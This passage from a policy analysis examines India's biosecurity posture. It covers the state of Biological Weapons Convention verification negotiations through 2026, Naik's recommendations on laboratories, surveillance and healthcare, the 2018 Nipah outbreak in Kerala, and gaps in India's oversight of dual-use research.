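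The paper says that only the investigation of an outbreak can demonstrate non-compliance. This leaves a large gap, because the treaty forbids countries to develop or stockpile biological weapons, and a country can do both without making anyone ill. The Soviet programme would have been just as illegal if the anthrax had never leaked. The framework already allows on-site checks before any outbreak, so the members could close much of the gap by letting investigators base findings on those checks too. They would still have to settle which body hears the case and who imposes penalties, which Zakaria and Naik leave open.

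### What India and other governments want

India's official position is legally more ambitious than Naik's but less specific about how to verify compliance. In *Statement by Mr. Anmol Sher Singh Bedi, Senior Adviser*, Bedi (2023) told the working group that India supports a comprehensive, legally binding protocol with verification that applies equally to all members. India later objected that Article VI, which covers complaints to the Security Council, lets one category of states shield itself from investigation, and suggested that members might have to amend the treaty.

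India and Naik also disagree about the yearly reports. Zakaria and Naik would redesign them to serve as evidence of compliance. India said in December 2024 that the reports are not a tool for assessing compliance, unless members expressly decide to use them that way. In August 2025, it said the reports could not replace formal declarations, which "must remain at the core of verification" (India, 2025).

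India and the 2025 framework differ more deeply on what to check. India wants verification to concentrate on the treaty's prohibitions, while the framework mainly grades protective measures such as laboratory procedures and disease surveillance. India's aim is closer to the treaty's purpose, but its diplomats have not explained how to achieve it. They have asked whether lists and thresholds are feasible or whether a more qualitative judgement would work better, a question to which Zakaria and Naik have at least offered an answer.

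Other governments are divided over visits. According to Revill, Russia and China support routine inspections of industry. The United States doubts that inspections would reveal much because the world has so many laboratories, although an American paper in 2024 expressed openness to yearly "familiarization visits". Revill recommends trial visits to find out whether they increase confidence and what they cost, which is a better next step than more debate about principle. Any permanent system would need far more than the roughly $2.1 million a year now spent on the treaty's secretariat.

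Countries can provide some transparency without a binding agreement. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed a platform for countries to share lessons from voluntary transparency exercises. It also stated that these exercises cannot substitute for verification. Participating countries choose what to show, so the exercises are more useful for testing methods than for detecting violations.

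### The talks in December 2026

In December 2024, the working group was close to agreeing to create two new bodies, one for scientific advice and one for international assistance. Revill recounts that a single delegation then objected to holding a special conference to approve them before the group had finished all its other work. Because the group decides by consensus, the objection blocked the plan.

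The BWC Working Group draft of October 2025 kept both bodies and proposed increasing the secretariat from four staff to seven. It also recommended another working group, open to all members, to develop "concrete compliance and verification measures". This group would consider mandatory declarations, on-site and off-site checks, ways to investigate suspected violations, and whether the treaty needs a dedicated organisation. The chairman has revised the draft many times since.

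CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by February 2026 there was clear consensus in favour of the new group, but not on its task. The United States wanted it to look only at Articles I and II, which cover the central ban and the destruction of existing weapons. Many others wanted a wider scope, and some of them hoped to include Article X's promises on sharing technology. Delegates also disagreed about whether to mention "legally-binding" measures.

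President Trump pledged American leadership on enforcing the treaty in a UN speech in September 2025 (Saric, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2025), but in August 2026 the American delegation was still questioning the words "legally-binding". Delegates settled most of the remaining points on the new group's agenda that month by borrowing language from Article I. By the end of the session they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to CBW Events. The result is less secure than that figure suggests, because every paragraph is provisional until the members accept the entire report, and the unsettled parts include the long-running dispute over export controls. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions.

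The group has five days to settle the rest at its last session, which opens on 7 December. The members will then meet from 14 to 16 December to set the dates of the 2027 Review Conference. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, cautions in *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) that new bodies will matter only if governments give them money, expertise and political support.

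Even if the session succeeds, the members will have agreed only to work on verification. Under the 2025 draft, the new group would report to the Review Conference after next, due in 2032, unless members called a special conference sooner. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, fears that if the session fails, "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events reports that individual delegates have begun to talk quietly about using a different forum, and Richard Guthrie suggests that the 1925 Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice. Using the Protocol might make it easier to investigate an alleged attack, but it bans only use, so it would give nobody a reason to look for a stockpile.

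## Laboratory safety and preparedness in India

India has to prepare for whatever the treaty fails to prevent. In the April 2019 document, Naik argued that even a simple biological agent, which a richer country could contain, might do serious damage in India. Primary care is weak in much of the country, and doctors identify the cause of a fever much less often than the global average. People live close together and many migrate for work, so an infection can spread far before anyone notices. The climate also suits many microbes.

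These conditions would help hide an attack. A hospital that sees undiagnosed fevers every season has little reason to suspect one more cluster. Naik judged real-time surveillance poor in 2019, so officials might learn of an unusual illness only after it had spread. She thinks an attack on farming could do even more harm than one on people, because so much of the population depends on farming.

*Why India Needs a National Biosecurity Policy*, by Surat Parvatam and Suryesh Namdeo in The Wire Science, lists similar weaknesses. It cites the 2021 Global Health Security Index, which compares countries' readiness for outbreaks and ranked India 66th overall, 70th for biosafety and 58th for biosecurity. The index is only a rough guide, since it ranked the United States first even though COVID-19 had already killed hundreds of thousands of Americans.

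### China, Pakistan and the evidence about them

Naik placed the world's countries on a chart, the "Bio-Weapons Monitor Radar", to judge who might attack India. One axis shows geographic risk, based on factors such as a country's distance from India and the number of travellers. The other shows retaliatory capability, meaning how well the country could respond to an armed strike. China and Pakistan rank highest, as "must watch neighbours", while 167 countries are on a safe list.

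Neither axis measures whether a country has a biological weapons programme. Any well-armed neighbour with busy borders would rank high, even without one. Naik's written analysis also considers past conflicts with India, other weapons of mass destruction, membership of the BWC and reports of illicit programmes, but she does not show how these affect a country's position. She calls the analysis preliminary. Distance also matters less for the kind of attack she expects. She says anyone with basic scientific facilities might manage a small act of sabotage, so a country on the safe list could carry one out too.

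The public evidence about foreign programmes is thin. Naik writes that many people believe China has an advanced programme, but she cites only a page on GlobalSecurity.org, a website about military affairs. She also repeats an allegation that as many as 12 members of the BWC, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, have continuing programmes. That figure comes from a 2002 article by the arms-control specialist Jonathan Tucker, and Naik's list for 2019 still includes Iraq and Libya. By then, American-led inspectors had found no active biological weapons programme in Iraq after the 2003 invasion, and Libya had publicly renounced weapons of mass destruction.

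Naik cites no evidence of a state programme in Pakistan. Her main concern there is armed groups, and she notes that al-Qaeda and Islamic State have pursued training in biological warfare elsewhere. India has reasons to watch both neighbours, but nothing she cites shows that either has biological weapons.

She suggests finding out more by looking for scientists who used to publish on gene editing or biological agents and have stopped. This might reveal secret work, but researchers also stop publishing because they retire, change fields or join companies, so the method would produce many false leads.

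Parvatam and Namdeo point out in The Wire Science that China and Pakistan jointly sponsored the Tianjin guidelines, a widely endorsed code of conduct for scientists, while India failed to take a leading role at the BWC. Sponsoring the code gives both countries the standing on biosecurity that Naik wants for India, though it proves nothing about what happens in secret laboratories.

### Nipah and the case for better clinics

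Naik mainly recommends universal healthcare, counting it as a defence against biological weapons because it helps in any outbreak, whether or not an enemy has been identified. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, has since made the same argument, telling a meeting in New Delhi that "strong health systems are strong security systems" (*Remarks by EAM Dr. S. Jaishankar at Conference*, 2025).

Naik's best example is the 2018 Nipah outbreak in the southern state of Kerala. Bats carry the Nipah virus, which can cause fatal inflammation of the brain in people. India's only BSL-4 laboratory was then in Pune, two states away. The Manipal Centre for Virus Research, in neighbouring Karnataka, was closer and could detect the virus. Naik credits the Manipal laboratory with saving "precious time" and Kerala's health service with containing the disease.

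Naik writes that there were few casualties, which is true only because few people caught the virus. The World Health Organization counted 19 cases, 17 of them fatal. Fast detection protected others from infection but could do little for patients who were already ill.

Naik suspects that the toll would have been much higher if the outbreak had happened elsewhere in India or if the patients had gone to a private hospital. The first suggestion is plausible, but the second fits the events badly, because doctors at a private hospital in Kozhikode suspected an unusual virus and sent samples to Manipal. Alert doctors and a capable laboratory within reach seem to have mattered more than who owned the hospital.

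They would have had to isolate patients, protect staff and trace contacts whether the virus had come from a bat, a laboratory or an attacker, so none of them needed to know its origin at the start. Finding the origin becomes urgent a little later, because an attacker might strike again in another city. The police would therefore need to secure evidence while doctors were still treating the first patients.

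In 2019 Naik recommended that hospitals treat unusual infections as likely attacks and have scientists sequence the agent's entire genome, which can sometimes show that somebody has altered it. She admits that the method is not always reliable, but the results would give scientists a record to compare with later outbreaks. Officials would have to keep such suspicions quiet until they had evidence, since India has many unexplained infections and a false alarm could cause panic or an accusation against a neighbouring country.

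Most of the plan is ordinary public health, which is useful every year, even without an attack. Naik wants diagnostic kits that work at the point of care, protective equipment for health workers, and agreed procedures for quarantine and for moving samples. She also wants the public to know how to visit patients and hold funerals safely, and mentions Bangladesh's detailed Nipah guideline. She doubts that Muntra, an unmanned Indian tank that can detect biological threats, would be much use in crowded places with poor roads.

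Naik asks for reports of insect attacks and unexplained crop failures, but concedes that it is hard to say how India would detect an attack on farming. If farms are as exposed as she thinks, India also needs field officers and laboratories for plant and animal disease, which spending on hospitals will not provide.

### Stopping misuse at its source

Better hospitals also do not stop anyone from taking a dangerous microbe out of a laboratory. Naik accepts this objection and proposes that laboratories adopt recognised safety standards and require ethics training for everyone who works in them. In 2023 she added a proposal for a national policy on the supply chains of biological products and on access to reagents, the substances scientists use in experiments.

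Ethics training is unlikely to dissuade someone who has decided to do harm. The biodefence scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters already knew the dangers. Training is more likely to help colleagues recognise and report odd behaviour, which Naik wants scientists to do.

Controls on reagents are of limited use because, as Naik noted, gene editing does not depend on any critical component that a government could restrict. They make the most sense for samples of dangerous microbes and for made-to-order DNA, where a supplier can check who the buyer is.

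Naik also wants penalties for breaking India's 2017 biosafety guidelines on research with recombinant DNA (DNA that scientists have combined from different sources), and objected that the guidelines set none. The laws behind the guidelines do set penalties, however. Breaking India's 1989 rules on hazardous microorganisms is punishable under the Environment (Protection) Act, and a 2005 law makes it a crime to make or possess a biological weapon. Her objection is strongest for a laboratory that neglects training or record-keeping without clearly breaking either law.

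Naik worries that expensive standards would hurt India's young biotechnology companies. Many more companies could now be affected. Jaishankar put the number of biotech start-ups at nearly 11,000 in 2025, up from 50 in 2014. In 2019 she left the balance between safety and cost to discussion with the people affected. Naik and Ramanathan's later common minimum programme for the treaty offers a better answer, because its requirements rise with the scale and risk of the work.

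India could base its own laboratory safety requirements on the risk of the work. A company that makes enzymes with baker's yeast might need only basic training and safe waste disposal, while a laboratory that grows live Nipah virus would need regular inspections, locked storage and vetted staff. Most start-ups would probably face only the cheaper requirements. A small company doing dangerous work should still have to meet the expensive ones, because a leak would be just as harmful from a new company as from an established one.

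### Who regulates Indian laboratories

India already sorts some research in this way. The US National Academies describe a system in which each organisation's biosafety committee reviews all its work with recombinant DNA. Depending on the category of experiment, the committee can note it, give permission or refer it to the Review Committee on Genetic Manipulation in the government's Department of Biotechnology. The Review Committee examines high-risk projects and can visit the laboratory before work begins. The Genetic Engineering Appraisal Committee, under the environment ministry, considers proposals to release modified organisms into the environment.

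The system's history helps explain what it covers. Mely Caballero-Anthony writes in *The Biological Weapons Convention at 50* (2025), a collection from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, that Asia's biosafety laws of the 1990s were mainly a response to worries about genetically modified organisms. Many countries added biosecurity measures only after the September 2001 attacks and the SARS epidemic. A committee that looks for accidental harm may approve a safe experiment whose published results would help an attacker.

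India does not appear to have a dedicated rule for dual-use research of concern. Shravishtha Ajaykumar writes in the Observer Research Foundation's *Foiled Ricin Terror Plot* (2026) that the country's biosafety system relies on Department of Biotechnology guidelines and institutional ethics committees and is not designed to address malicious use. The laws on terrorism and chemical weapons allow the police to prosecute, but they mostly apply after someone has started to do harm. India also controls exports of dual-use materials, but these controls do not cover whether a scientist should carry out an experiment within the country.

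Ajaykumar wrote after an alleged plot came to light in November 2025. Police in Gujarat arrested a doctor and several associates and accused them of preparing to use ricin, a plant toxin, in a terrorist attack. Investigators say the doctor was in touch with a handler linked to Islamic State's Afghan branch. If the allegations are true, stricter rules for high-containment laboratories would have made little difference, because ricin comes from castor, an ordinary crop. Ajaykumar recommends checks by suppliers, better records of trade in dual-use materials and stronger ethics training, all close to what Naik proposed.

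Responsibility for biosecurity is also scattered. Parvatam and Namdeo explain in The Wire Science that officials treat it as a health matter for the states, a scientific matter for the Department of Biotechnology, and a security matter for the defence ministry. The National Disaster Management Authority also has a role. They found no national biosecurity policy to connect these bodies and want a single body to take charge.

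### More high-containment laboratories

In 2019 Naik asked India to upgrade selected laboratories to BSL-3 or, ideally, BSL-4, so that doctors would get answers sooner. A health-infrastructure programme the government launched in October 2021 included plans for nine BSL-3 laboratories and four regional virology institutes. In December 2025 Jaishankar spoke of India's "advanced BSL-3 and BSL-4 facilities", but did not say how many India had.

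More laboratories also mean more places where an accident can happen. Worldcrunch cites an analysis of the scientific literature that found 94 leaks worldwide between 2000 and 2021, which infected 309 people and killed eight. Those are small numbers for 22 years, but they include only published accidents, and one escape of a virus that spreads easily could do more damage than all of them together. Kerala's experience supports building laboratories where distance would otherwise delay a diagnosis, but not in every city that wants one for prestige.

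The Department of Biotechnology issued guidelines in 2020 for setting up BSL-2 and BSL-3 laboratories and certifying the BSL-3 ones. The Observer Research Foundation's *Laboratory Biosafety in India* uses categories that show how laboratories at the same biosafety level can do very different work. One category covers laboratories that diagnose disease but also grow dangerous agents, such as drug-resistant tuberculosis, and experiment on animals. These need closer supervision than a laboratory that only tests patients' samples. Certifying a laboratory also doesn't determine whether a particular experiment should take place there, so it cannot replace a review of dual-use research.

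### A surveillance hub

In 2023, Naik proposed that India set up a hub to identify biological threats early. The hub would monitor digital content for signs of unusual events, and a team of farming and public health experts, statisticians, epidemiologists and security analysts would assess the findings. Trained officers could then collect samples in the field. For example, if reports of dying cattle appeared in two districts, the team could compare them with known diseases and send someone to investigate.

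Naik's proposed hub would support the intelligence agencies and work with the relevant ministries. An article in Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, proposes a full-time office for biological threats under the National Disaster Management Authority, with members from ministries, companies and universities. Naik's hub would be more likely to connect an outbreak with intelligence about an attacker. The disaster office might get honest reports more easily, because a hospital or state government may hesitate to share bad news with an organisation close to the intelligence services.

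India has improved part of the system that Naik criticised. In April 2021 the health ministry launched the Integrated Health Information Platform, which collects reports of human disease digitally in near real time. This is faster than the old paper-based reporting, but it still depends on patients reaching a clinic and doctors recognising the disease. The Takshashila Institution lists an article that Naik co-wrote on tracking disease through wastewater. Sewage tests can reveal an infection in a neighbourhood even when few people there see a doctor.

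### India's proposal to other countries

India has presented a *National Implementation Framework* to the BWC's members. Jaishankar said it covers identifying high-risk agents, overseeing dual-use research, domestic reporting, managing incidents and continuous training. Sharma (2025), writing in an Indian journal on chemical and biological weapons, lists several of these among the main subjects India has raised in the working group.

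The Permanent Mission of India to the UN describes the framework's measures as "guidance or options" that each country can adapt to its own laws and circumstances, so despite its name, the framework does not set new rules for India. The measures include "developing oversight mechanisms" for research with dual-use potential. Such oversight is the main thing missing from India's own regulation.

India has therefore met Naik's recommendations unevenly, and has made the most progress on laboratories and disease reporting. Jaishankar says that investment in healthcare has grown sharply, though universal care remains a distant goal. At the BWC, India has asked for regular reviews of new science, much as Naik did when she proposed a scientific board in 2019.

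There has been less progress on preventing misuse. Ajaykumar was still asking for supplier checks and better ethical instruction in 2026, seven years after Naik called for mandatory training. The measures Jaishankar described also include no clear equivalent of the surveillance hub Naik proposed for both farms and hospitals, or of the specific penalties Naik proposed for laboratories that ignore the biosafety guidelines. India could begin with its own framework, since it can adopt every measure in it at home without waiting for the other members to agree.
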